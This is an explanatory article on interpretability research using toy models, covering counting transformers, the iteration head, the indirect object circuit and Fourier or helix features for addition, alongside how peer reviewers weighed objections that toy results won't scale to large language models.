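They also trained transformers with embeddings of 16, 32 and 64 dimensions on vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens. Errors grew with the vocabulary until the networks did no better than guessing the average count. With larger embeddings, more layers or more attention heads, this happened at a larger vocabulary size. The abstract describes a strict drop in performance when the vocabulary size equals the embedding dimension, but the experiments section describes steady degradation. The experiments are stronger evidence that vocabulary size matters than that there is a sharp threshold.

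The paper also includes the larger experiment a sceptical reviewer might ask for. Yehudai and colleagues tested four language models with roughly 2 to 4 billion weights, which had to answer immediately with a number. All four counted worse as sequences grew longer. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, which were trained on more code, mathematics or synthetic data, did much better than Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. From this the researchers conclude that the remaining failures are inherent in the architecture. That goes too far, because the choice of training data made such a difference. The test also measured only answers, so it can't show that these models miscount for the reason given in the proofs. The researchers leave much larger models to future work.

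### From preprint to proceedings

Both papers first appeared as preprints in July 2024. Behrens and colleagues presented theirs at an ICML 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, then published it in the main ICML 2025 proceedings with a revised abstract. The early version opens with a description of the work as a comprehensive analysis of simple transformers on one task. The ICML version opens with "Next to scaling considerations", followed by the argument that design choices also shape what transformers learn. The new opening gives readers who care mainly about large models a reason to continue, but nothing public shows whether a reviewer prompted the change.

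Yehudai and colleagues published their paper in August 2026 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, which is smaller than the three large conferences. The two-year gap doesn't show that other venues rejected it. The published version discusses work from 2025, so the researchers revised it at least once. They write there that earlier counting studies, including the one by Behrens and colleagues, don't account for the connection between counting and vocabulary size. This is hard to reconcile with the ICML abstract, which lists vocabulary and embedding sizes among the things that affect counting. Yehudai and colleagues have new theorems about that connection, so they could have made a weaker claim about earlier work without losing much. Overlap with earlier work is among the most common complaints in ICLR reviews, and many papers now study counting.

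ICLR has accepted at least two other counting papers. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (ICLR 2025), Chang and Bisk trained transformers and several other kinds of network to count, then tested them on longer inputs than they had seen in training. Language models often fail on such inputs, and Chang and Bisk present counting as the simplest case of this problem. In *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025, accepted at ICLR 2026), Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues take a theoretical approach and study which properties of token counts a transformer can express, such as whether one token occurs more often than another.

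### The iteration head

Language models often do better on a problem when they write out intermediate steps, called chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) looked for a mechanism behind this in transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. One of their tasks was parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The network had to write the running answer after each digit, so for the input 1 0 1 1 it should write 1, 1, 0, 1.

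To write each new step, the network needs its previous answer and the next digit of the input. The previous answer is easy to find, since it is the last thing the network wrote. Finding the right digit takes two steps:

- The attention head in the first layer finds the marker that ends the input. In the example the marker is at position 5. When the network is about to write its third answer, its latest answer is at position 7, and 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
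- The attention head in the second layer goes to position 3 of the input and fetches the digit there, a 1.

The feed-forward layer then combines this 1 with the previous answer, also 1, and gets 0. Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head. The attention pattern does not depend on the task being parity, because only the final feed-forward layer contains the rule for updating the answer.

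In a demanding test of this circuit, the researchers trained a network to copy its input and then retrained only the second feed-forward layer on parity. The network reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data. Ablation also supported the explanation. The network still worked perfectly when it could use only the attention links that the theory requires, and removing the key link in either layer reduced its accuracy almost to chance. In another experiment, training first on a different step-by-step task for 200 passes cut the total needed to learn parity from about 1,000 passes to fewer than 300.

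Cabannes and colleagues report that the circuit isn't the only solution. Networks with small embeddings sometimes learned other arrangements, and even a one-layer network learned to write correct steps for parity. They still suggest that large language models are likely to develop similar circuits, and they call this a "credible explanation" of how well such models reason in steps, though they tested no language model. Most of their wording is cautious, and they say they hope to shed light on larger models. On the required NeurIPS checklist, however, they wrote only that the limitations of a synthetic study should be clear to the reader, and a reviewer could reasonably have asked for more.

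NeurIPS accepted the paper for its 2024 main track, and it also appeared at the ICML workshop where Behrens and colleagues presented theirs. The acceptance is the only evidence of how the NeurIPS reviewers judged it. Its experiments took about 12,000 GPU hours, so toy-model research can require a lot of computation.

### Physics of Language Models

The "Physics of Language Models" series, led by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, also uses synthetic data, but with larger networks and much broader conclusions. Its stated aim, in the description of a 2024 ICML tutorial, is to discover "universal laws of all LLMs". In the most disputed instalment, Part 2.1, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) ask whether language models learn to reason about school mathematics or only memorise templates, and what hidden process the models use.

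The researchers trained a modified version of GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch on word problems generated by a program. Each problem was made from a network of quantities that depend on one another. The sentences follow a template, such as "The number of each Dance Studio's School Daypack equals 17", and the solutions calculate the quantities one at a time, modulo 23. The trained model solved 99% of new problems like those it was trained on and did well on longer ones. It also almost always gave the shortest solution, leaving out quantities the question didn't require. The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal signals. The probe results indicated that the model had worked out which quantities it would need before it began to write.

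Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, criticized the synthetic math problems of Ye and colleagues in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (August 2024). He calls the problems gibberish and says they have almost nothing in common with real ones. In a typical school problem, a farmer milks her cows and sells some of the milk, and the reader has to know that selling milk leaves her with less of it. The synthetic problems require no such knowledge, because Ye and colleagues deliberately left it out to avoid the difficulties of common sense. They also call their data highly diverse, because problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion possible solution templates. Davis answers that this amounts to only a handful of choices per operation, far less variety than ordinary English has.

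The modulus also bothers Davis. It keeps numbers small and leaves only 1,587 different sums, differences and products to learn, but it also means that if seven children have 20 cookies each, they have two cookies in total. Davis suggests choosing small, plausible values for the quantities first and then writing sentences to fit them. This would have made the modulus unnecessary and taken the researchers little work.

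Davis's broader objection is that the network isn't a language model at all. It has the same architecture as one, but it learned from a few hundred words and about half a dozen sentence patterns, and Davis thinks training data matters at least as much as architecture. He accepts one of the main results, that the network learns to produce the shortest solutions, and finds it "rather interesting". But he argues that the result about planning ahead adds nothing, because the network couldn't give the shortest solution without having worked it out in advance. However, the network can write the first step once it has found one quantity that the solution needs, before it has the complete list, so the probes could have shown something that the answers alone did not.

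Ye and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply. Davis anticipates the most likely one, that the experiment was meant to be abstract and controlled, like an idealised experiment in physics. He asks why they then used word problems instead of plain equations modulo 23. He says he wouldn't have written his critique if the title and text had presented the work as a study of how a transformer handles systems of such equations. So he objects much less to the toy task than to the conclusions drawn from it.

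ICLR accepted the paper for its 2025 conference, after Davis's critique had appeared. The questions in the published abstract are still about language models in general. The conference summary slide, also titled *Physics of Language Models*, goes further and presents the finding that deeper networks handle long chains of reasoning better as a refutation of OpenAI's scaling law, which it sums up as "only size matters". That law came from measuring how well language models predict ordinary text, so an experiment on artificial sums can't refute it, though it can suggest that depth matters for some kinds of reasoning.

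Other parts of the series make a better case for synthetic data. *Physics of Language Models: Part 1* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025), published in TMLR, studies how networks learn artificial grammars. It also found that attention which only averages over tokens, as in the first counting method, works surprisingly well. This helped to motivate Part 4.1, a NeurIPS 2025 poster in which Allen-Zhu proposes "Canon layers", small additions to a network that mix the representations of neighbouring tokens. He argues that when universities compare designs by training models with about a billion weights on ordinary text, noise often hides the differences, whereas synthetic tasks can test one ability at a time. A new component is also easier to check than a universal law, because anyone can add it to a model trained on real text and see whether the model improves. Allen-Zhu reports that he has follow-up models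 with 1 to 8 billion weights trained on real data, but he left them out of the submission.

### What the accepted papers offered

| Paper | Venue | Main contribution | Connection to large models | Reach of the claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behrens and colleagues | ICML 2025 | Two counting methods, found in trained networks | Slight | Mostly small transformers |
| Yehudai and colleagues | UAI 2026 | Theorems on counting | Counting errors in four language models | Limits of transformers in general |
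| Cabannes and colleagues | NeurIPS 2024 | A reusable circuit | Step-by-step reasoning | Cautious suggestions about large models |
| Ye and colleagues | ICLR 2025 | Signs of planning in a trained network | School mathematics | Language models in general |
| Allen-Zhu, Part 4.1 | NeurIPS 2025 | A new network component | Design of language models | Design of language models |

Besides explaining a small network, each of these papers has a theorem, a mechanism that carries over to another task, a component other people can use, or a connection to something large models do well or badly. No single one of these seems necessary. Behrens and colleagues had little to say about large models, and Cabannes and colleagues had no known failure to explain. This pattern comes from a handful of accepted papers, and rejected papers may have had the same strengths.

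A surprising phenomenon seems to matter less for these tasks than it did for grokking. The blog post *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts* argues that researchers can publish a phenomenon only if it appears in many settings or is striking and unexpected, as grokking was, and that this standard holds the field back. The counting papers avoided this standard by offering methods and proofs instead of a new phenomenon.

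Papers didn't have to make modest claims to be accepted either, since ICLR accepted the one with the broadest claims about language models. But Davis wrote his critique in response to those claims, and he said a narrower title and presentation would have prevented it.

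## How authors answer the objection and what review improves

Ye and colleagues could have answered most of Davis's criticism by changing their title and some of their wording. A reviewer who doubts that a toy result will hold in a chatbot may be harder to satisfy. Authors can run a larger model, show the effect on natural data, narrow the claim, or argue that scale is irrelevant. Each reply answers only some of the doubts behind the scaling objection.

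### Four replies

Training a larger network on the same task tests whether a result depends on size. If a network fifty times bigger also adds by placing numbers on a circle, the circle isn't a side effect of using a small network. Repeating the analysis on the larger network can also address the worry that the method takes too much work. These experiments reveal little about chatbots, which learn from very different data.

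Authors can answer doubts about whether an effect occurs in practice by finding it in natural data or in a model trained on such data. Yehudai and colleagues did this by showing that four language models counted worse as sequences grew longer. Such evidence doesn't show that the mechanism is the same as in the toy model, or that the effect holds in larger networks. *Omnigrok*, for example, induced grokking on images and film reviews, but in small networks.

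Narrowing the claim takes no computing power and removes the need for evidence from larger models. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the main language processing conferences, asks reviewers in its guidelines to watch for papers that test language models of a certain size and then draw conclusions about language models in general. But a narrower claim won't persuade a reviewer who thinks the result is useless.

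The argument that scale is irrelevant is aimed at this last reviewer. The anonymous essay *The Pea, the Mouse and the LLM*, whose author has repeatedly been asked to prove that small-model results apply to large language models, illustrates the argument with a story about the cancer researcher Judah Folkman. When a reporter asked what it meant that his drugs had cured cancer in laboratory mice, Folkman replied that if you were a mouse with cancer, he could probably cure you. The essay suggests that NeurIPS, with its present attitudes, would probably have rejected his discovery.

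The comparison makes toy models look more relevant than they are, since Folkman's mice had the kind of disease he hoped to treat in people. His answer is still a good example for authors because he claimed only what he had shown. The reply works best for papers that test interpretability methods on networks whose algorithms researchers already know. It works badly when authors promise insight into chatbots in the introduction, because they can't then dismiss concerns about scale in the rebuttal.

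### A 20-layer network for the reviewers

Gontier, Sinha and colleagues (2020) used nearly all of these replies in a single short rebuttal for *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*. The paper used computer-generated puzzles about families to test whether transformers can learn to reason in steps and write out a proof. A story might state that Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, Florence is Gregorio's sister and Gregorio is Natasha's brother. The network then has to work out how Florence is related to Betty. One proof infers that Gregorio is Betty's grandson, and from this that Florence is Betty's granddaughter.

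The researchers trained networks on stories with two, four or six facts and tested them on stories with two to ten. When the stories used fixed sentence templates, most versions of the network also did well with three and five facts, but all struggled with longer stories. The networks generally answered better when the proof started from the conclusion, and often better still when they skipped the proof.

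NeurIPS (2020) published all four reviews. The main networks had about 2.5 million weights and a vocabulary of 90 tokens, and Reviewer 3 objected to both numbers. They pointed out that typical transformer language models had 100 million weights or more, and called the dataset "somewhat toy". They also suggested trying GPT-2, found the results unsurprising, and gave the paper a score of 4.

Reviewer 2 also asked whether more layers would help with longer proofs, but was more concerned that the paper oversold its task as reasoning in natural language, when every sentence in its main experiments came from a template. Apart from the names and family relations, the words were "basically separators". The paper included results on more natural sentences, but they were weaker and appeared in the appendix.

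In the rebuttal, Gontier and colleagues conceded that 2.5 million weights was small. They trained a 20-layer network with 145 million weights on the same data and measured its ability to generalise at 43%, compared with 46% for the small network. In the final paper, they describe the two results as almost identical and add that the large network, when it had to write proofs, did no better than the small one did without writing them. The larger network therefore did not change their conclusion about long proofs.

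Reviewer 3's request was fair, because the paper drew conclusions about transformer language models in general. Making the network 58 times bigger was a reasonable test of whether size alone would solve the problem. But both networks were trained only on the puzzles, so the published comparison can't show how a model also trained on ordinary text would do. It also covers only one style of proof for the larger network.

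In the final paper, GPT-2 models that had already learned from ordinary text generally did better on the puzzles than models of the same size and design trained only on the puzzles. The gain was negligible for one style of proof and larger for others. In the rebuttal, the researchers had reported similar trends for the two kinds of model but admitted that this needed more work. They also tried a design with separate parts for reading the story and writing the answer, and it did badly even on stories with three and five facts. Prior training and design both seem to have mattered more than the number of weights.

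The results on natural language changed the conclusion most, and they showed readers more about the limits of the finding than the 20-layer network did. Crowd workers had written thousands of natural sentences for the puzzles, such as one about a brother taking his sister to a baseball game. Networks trained on these stories failed to generalise even to three and five facts. Gontier and colleagues moved these results into the main figures, as two reviewers had urged. The final paper states that networks can cope with new proof steps inside the trained range only when the language is simple.

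The researchers also defended the toy task itself. With 20 possible people and 20 kinds of relationship, there are

$$20 \times 20 \times 20 = 8{,}000$$

possible facts, few enough for them to control exactly what a network had seen. If networks generalise poorly even in such a simple setting, they argued, their reasoning deserves closer inspection. This is a better defence of a negative result than of a positive one. Success on simple stories might disappear in ordinary language, whereas ordinary language is unlikely to make a long proof easier for the same network.

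Reviewer 3 raised the score from 4 to 5. The new experiments had dealt with the concern about size, but the reviewer still worried that the conclusions might be about writing these particular proofs and not about reasoning. Training an even larger network on the same puzzles wouldn't have addressed that worry. In a summary that NeurIPS also published, the area chair calls the main claims sound and significant, but notes that reviewers found the link to natural language potentially a bit misleading. The authors only partly fixed this, since the final abstract still refers to "a logical reasoning task in natural language".

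### Finding the other name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) was less open to the scaling objection from the start because it studied a real language model, GPT-2 small. The task, indirect object identification, was to finish a sentence that mentions two people. In one example, Mary and John have gone to the store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The sentences were synthetic, made from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects, but the model had learned from ordinary text.

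GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The researchers identified a circuit of 26 heads that does most of the work in three steps:

- Some heads notice, at the second "John", that this name has already appeared.
- Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John".
- A last group, called name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

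They traced the circuit backwards from the output. At each stage they replaced one head's signal with the signal it produced on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" fell. When they removed all the name movers, which they had expected to be indispensable, the preference fell by only 5% because other heads took over.

Choosing the replacement signals was difficult. In an early version of the work, the researchers ablated heads by replacing their output with its average over sentences of the same kind. Those sentences always repeat one name, so the average still carried information about the repetition, and the heads that detect repetition looked unimportant. The researchers fixed this by averaging over sentences with three different names. The same mistake could have happened in a network of any size.

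Wang and colleagues measured the model's preference by the logit difference, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" before the model converts scores to probabilities. The average was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". When they ablated every head outside the circuit, 87% of the average difference remained. But when they deliberately searched for weaknesses, they found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by as much as 3.09.

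The circuit also suggested a way to confuse the model. If the model picks the name that hasn't been repeated, an extra sentence about Mary should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. With such a sentence, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, but knowing it led them to a correct prediction.

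### What the critical reviewer found

Wang and colleagues published the paper at ICLR 2023. Lawrence Chan, who helped with the rebuttals, later wrote a public assessment of the paper that describes its reviews and quotes a request from the program chairs. The rest of this history relies on his account. His praise for the paper's harshest critic is fairly credible because he had helped to defend the paper.

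According to Chan, the reviewer noticed that the paper had defined its task incorrectly. The November 2022 preprint defines the task as predicting the indirect object, so that the sentence "should be completed with" that name. But the circuit was meant to explain why "Mary" gets a higher score than "John", which is a weaker requirement. A model would meet it even if it ranked "the" as the most likely next word, followed by "Mary" and then "John".

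The difference is large in practice. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of the examples, but the average probability it gave to the right name was only 49%. The preprint reported both figures without adjusting the definition. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task. Prompts and scoring rules can differ between studies, so these numbers are hard to interpret unless the authors state what counts as success. Chan recalls that the paper made its definition clear only near the end of review, thanks to this reviewer.

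The reviewer also questioned the metric. Let $d$ be the logit difference on one sentence. Wang and colleagues compared the averages for the full model and the circuit,

$$\left|\,\text{mean}(d_{\text{model}}) - \text{mean}(d_{\text{circuit}})\,\right|,$$

whereas one could instead average the gap on each sentence,

$$\text{mean}\left(\left|\,d_{\text{model}} - d_{\text{circuit}}\,\right|\right).$$

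Suppose the model's differences on two sentences are 5 and 2, and the circuit's are 2 and 5. Both average 3.5, so the first measure is 0 and the circuit looks perfect. The second measure is 3, because the circuit is off by 3 on each sentence.

Chan agrees that the circuit does not score well on the second measure. He still prefers the first measure for this task, because an explanation of why a model performs well doesn't have to account for random variation between sentences. He adds that the choice depends on the purpose, since someone who wants to know why the model sometimes fails needs an explanation that works sentence by sentence.

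The program chairs asked for changes to the writing. They wanted a stronger, more critical discussion of limitations, and told the authors to justify their claims or avoid overstating them. Chan writes that review considerably toned down several strong claims, and that the experience made him more favourable to academic peer review.

A larger model would not have fixed any of these problems. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next model up. Again only a few heads directly influenced the output, but not all of them attended to the names, which suggested more complicated behaviour. This was a useful warning against assuming that larger models have the same circuit. But repeating the entire analysis on GPT-2 medium would have given the team a second circuit without correcting its wrong description of the task.

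Review didn't catch every problem. Alexandre Variengien, one of the paper's authors, later tried a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces whatever an explanation treats as irrelevant with signals from other inputs. About half of the original logit difference survived, so the circuit was probably missing something important. Reviewers could hardly have asked for this test, since the paper had inspired it.

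Chan's own doubts include one about scale. Suppose random guessing gives a loss of 10, a large model has a loss of 2.1, and the part of it that researchers can explain has a loss of 2.6. They could report that they had recovered

$$\frac{10 - 2.6}{10 - 2.1} \approx 93.7\%$$

of the performance. Yet a model a hundredth or a thousandth of the size might also reach 2.6, in which case the explanation could be missing exactly what the large model does better. Chan directs this at circuit research in general. A reviewer could deal with it without asking for a larger model, by asking the authors to report the loss itself beside the percentage and to say how small a model would match it.

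### What the extra work costs

Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LAZYREVIEW A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, labelled superficial criticism in 500 passages from reviews of language-processing papers. Of the kinds they looked for, the most common was asking for extra experiments without explaining why the paper needed them. The language model GPT-4 had selected passages likely to contain superficial criticism, so the result doesn't show how often reviewers make such requests overall. The annotators also agreed only moderately on the labels.

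ACL Rolling Review sensibly tells reviewers that a missing experiment is a reason to reject a paper only if the paper's claim depends on it, and that they must explain why it does. Otherwise, the request is a suggestion. Reviewer 3's 2020 request for a larger network passes this test. ACL Rolling Review also criticises the assumption that researchers can ask scientific questions only of the "best" models.

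Larger experiments are also easier for some groups than others. Gontier and colleagues could train a network with 145 million weights in time for the rebuttal partly because the company Element AI, where one of them also worked, supplied the computing power. Without such a partner, other authors might have had to answer the same reviewer with only an argument.

The results may then go in an appendix, where few people look. The 20-layer network, GPT-2 and the separate reading-and-writing design are all in the appendix of the 2020 paper, and ACL Rolling Review doesn't require reviewers to read appendices. Speculation can end up there too, as it did in the modular addition paper by Nanda and colleagues. Under the guidelines, authors can include speculation if they mark it clearly, so a labelled paragraph in the main text should be acceptable. Nanda counts the indirect object paper among his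 favourites of 2022, but he didn't find it easy to read and guessed that trying to conform to peer review had made it somewhat worse.

ACL Rolling Review warns reviewers against asking for many new experiments if no result would considerably change their opinion. A reviewer who thinks a synthetic task can't reveal anything about reasoning should say so in the first review, so that the authors can spend the rebuttal defending the task instead of training a larger network on it.

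## Which toy results were later found in language models

A reviewer who writes that a toy result won't scale is making a prediction, and enough time has passed to check it for some older papers. A toy study can influence later work in three ways, which people often treat as one. Researchers may find the toy model's mechanism in a language model. They may find that a method or idea from the study helps them analyse language models, even if those models work differently from the toy model. Or they may cite the study without testing its results on anything larger.

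Citations are the easiest evidence to count, but also the weakest. Jeffares and van der Schaar report that the papers that introduced grokking, double descent and the lottery ticket hypothesis had 7,272 citations between them by June 2025. At least one of the three names appeared in 149 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2024, but that count includes passing mentions. *Agentic Large Language Models*, for example, discusses grokking but cites evidence only from small algorithmic tasks.

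### Addition in pretrained models

The small network that adds modulo 113 places numbers on circles and adds two numbers by rotating the position of one by the angle of the other. This method alone isn't enough for a language model doing ordinary addition, where 60 + 60 is 120, not 7. The model has to represent the size of the answer as well as its position on a circle.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for waves in GPT-2-XL, a language model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights. They trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of new sums right, and then read its top prediction after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30 the prediction was usually wrong but often within 10 of the answer, which suggests that the model computed the sum in stages rather than just recalling it.

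For 15 + 93, some parts of the network favoured numbers near 108, while others favoured all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8. Waves that rise and fall only a few times over the whole range of numbers can narrow down the answer's approximate size, and waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers can identify its last digit. Together these are enough to find the answer, because 108 is the only number between 104 and 112 that ends in 8.

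Zhou and colleagues tested this account by filtering slow or fast waves out of the feed-forward layers, the attention layers or both. The table shows the accuracy after filtering.

| Waves removed | From feed-forward layers | From attention layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

The mistakes also fit this account. Without slow waves in the feed-forward layers, answers tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Without fast waves in the attention layers, answers were off by less than 6.

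However, the toy network developed its waves while learning to add, whereas language models seem to pick theirs up from ordinary text, in which people write numbers in base 10. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random weights, the fast waves never appeared, accuracy stopped at 94.4%, and many answers were off by one. GPT-2-small reached only 54% from random weights, but 100% when the researchers gave it number embeddings from a model already trained on text. The toy result therefore does not hold for every large network trained on sums.

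The researchers found similar waves in two models they hadn't trained further, GPT-J and Phi-2. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they could see only the answers, and every wrong answer was off by a multiple of 10. This is weak evidence of waves, since people who forget to carry also make errors of this kind.

### A helix and a missing step

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without any extra training on sums. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models represent a number $a$ by nine values, which are $a$ itself and the pair

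$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right), \quad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right)$$

for each of the periods $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A circle stretched along a line is a helix, like a spiral staircase. The line matters because all four periods divide 100, so 8 and 108 occupy the same point on every circle and only the line separates them.

To test the helix, the researchers ran a model on one sum, replaced its internal signal for the first number with the signal from another sum, and measured how much the score of the other sum's answer rose. In GPT-J, copying the entire signal raised the score by 8.34. Copying only the nine-value helix raised it by 7.21, while a standard nine-dimensional statistical summary raised it by 6.13 and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. Removing the helix from the signal hurt performance about as much as removing the entire signal. The helix did worse than the statistical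 summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the two helices to the end of the prompt. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock, the algorithm from the small modular addition network. But they couldn't find out how layers 14 to 18 combine two helices into one, and only suspect that the layers use the trigonometric identities. That step distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza, the rival algorithm that takes the midpoint of two positions. There is therefore strong evidence that these models represent numbers much as the toy network does, but incomplete evidence that they add them in the same way.

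### The rival account

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion weights. They concluded that language models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. In the 8-billion-weight Llama, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to produce the right answers.

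Many of these neurons followed simple rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron was active because the answer lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of all numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers or to particular remainders. Each rule slightly raises the score of the right answer, 158, and together they make its score the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule, but the researchers wrote the list of rules themselves, and an overlap of more than 60% counted as a match.

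They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On sums the rule applied to, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because several rules support each answer.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Both teams found that a few attention heads carry the numbers to the end of the prompt and that feed-forward layers do most of the calculation. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a heuristic in one account and a wave of period 2 in the other. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 has a similar function to the slow waves in GPT-2-XL. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the waves exist, but consider them only part of the mechanism.

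The remaining disagreement is about how the neurons work together. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that they jointly build one representation of the sum, a helix, from which later layers read the answer, while Nikankin and colleagues argue that each neuron is a separate heuristic that favours certain answers. Researchers could test this by shifting the sum's position by one step on the circle of period 10 and checking whether the last digit usually changes by one. A consistent change would favour the helix, and an inconsistent one would favour the heuristics. Existing experiments favour the helix for GPT-J, but less clearly for Llama, where the sum's helix had less effect on the answer.

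Language models also differ from one another. In the specially trained GPT-2-XL, attention did much of the computation for the last digit, whereas in GPT-J it mostly moved information. Models such as Gemma 2 split numbers into single digits, so they must need a further step to combine them.

In its 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition. For 36 + 59, one path through the model estimated the sum, while another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ended in 5. This resembles both the division between slow and fast waves and a collection of rules, so it doesn't settle the dispute. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1 rather than these two paths.

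The tracing method replaces the model's feed-forward layers with a substitute that is easier to read. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, one such substitute, run in place of the original layers of an 18-layer model, chose the same next token as the original model on only about half of the prompts. To trace a single prompt, researchers correct the substitute's errors and freeze the model's attention patterns, so the tracing can't explain why the model attends where it does.

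Because of the toy result, researchers looked for circles and waves in language models, which they might not otherwise have done, and found both. A reviewer in 2022 who doubted that language models add in the same way as the toy network would still have been partly right.

### Counting characters in Claude

Language models can break lines at a fixed width, although they receive text as tokens and are not told how many characters each token contains. Suppose each line can hold 40 characters and the current one has 34. Adding a space and "because" would bring it to 34 + 1 + 7 = 42, so the line has to end first, but "when" would bring it only to 39 and fits. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

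The model first adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. It represents the running total as a point on a curve in a space of a few dimensions, with neighbouring counts close together. Attention heads then rotate this curve relative to a similar one for the line width, so that the two align when the line is nearly full. The model uses this to work out how much space is left and compares that with the length of the next word.

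Gurnee and colleagues found that families of features divide the curve into overlapping stretches. One feature might be most active around 35 characters and fade on either side. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. A curve is a good compromise for storing a count, because a straight line would leave neighbouring counts hard to tell apart and a separate dimension for every count would leave the model less space for other things.

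The small counting networks averaged or compared tokens to count how often one of them appeared, whereas Claude has to add up lengths and compare the total with a limit. Attention gathers information from many positions in both cases, but transformers use attention for that in almost every task. The study of Claude therefore neither confirms nor refutes the toy papers. Testing the toy papers' mechanisms would require a language model that is counting repeated words.

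A different toy model comes much closer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) includes a short experiment by Chris Olah and Joshua Batson, who both later worked on the line-length study. They arranged a large number of features around a circle. Each data point had an angle $\theta$ and a strength $m$, and the feature at angle $\phi$ had the value

$$m\cos\left(\frac{\phi-\theta}{\ell}\right)$$

if it was close enough to $\theta$, and zero otherwise. The number $\ell$ sets how close is close enough. With $\ell = 1/3$, a data point at 90° activates the features between 60° and 120°. Olah and Batson wanted to know whether a small network that had to store such data would represent the angle continuously or divide the circle into separate units. They saw signs of division, which they called "emergent discretization", and suspected that it might be important in many problems.

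Two years later, researchers found that Claude's counts lie on a curve, which a family of features divides into stretches. The toy experiment had raised the right question, but its results were very preliminary, and Olah and Batson warned that faulty training might have caused some of the division. They also drew on earlier work on image networks, in which about ten neurons each respond to curves at a particular range of angles. The experiment probably helped the researchers recognise what they later found, but it didn't predict how Claude counts.

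In a follow-up on open models, T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* also found features that peak at particular positions in a line. Model size alone didn't determine how well a model placed line breaks, which is a problem for reviewers who treat size as the only difference between a toy and a real system. T-Tech also compared the features with their automatically generated descriptions, which often missed the features' role in counting.

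### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition is the toy result with the largest practical consequences. Anthropic studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In the simplest case, a network with two dimensions has to store five features, each either present or absent.

If the network gives A and B a dimension each, it loses the other three features. It can instead assign each feature an arrow from the centre of a regular pentagon to a different corner, so that neighbouring arrows are 72° apart. To store an input, it adds up the arrows of the features that are present. To check for a feature, it measures how far the total points along that feature's arrow, subtracts a threshold of 0.31 and replaces negative results with zero.

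| Feature | Reading with only A present | After threshold | Reading with A and C present | After threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| B | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| C | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| D | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| E | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only A is present, the network recovers only A. When A and C are both present, their arrows add up to one that points exactly along B, so the network detects B, which is absent, and misses A and C.

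Superposition is more useful when features rarely occur together. If each of five features is independently present 1% of the time, only about 2% of the inputs with any feature have more than one. If each is present half the time, 84% do. Anthropic's small networks learned to use superposition when features were rare, and often arranged them in regular shapes such as a pentagon. This suggested why single neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. It also suggested that researchers should look for directions, since a feature need not correspond to a single neuron.

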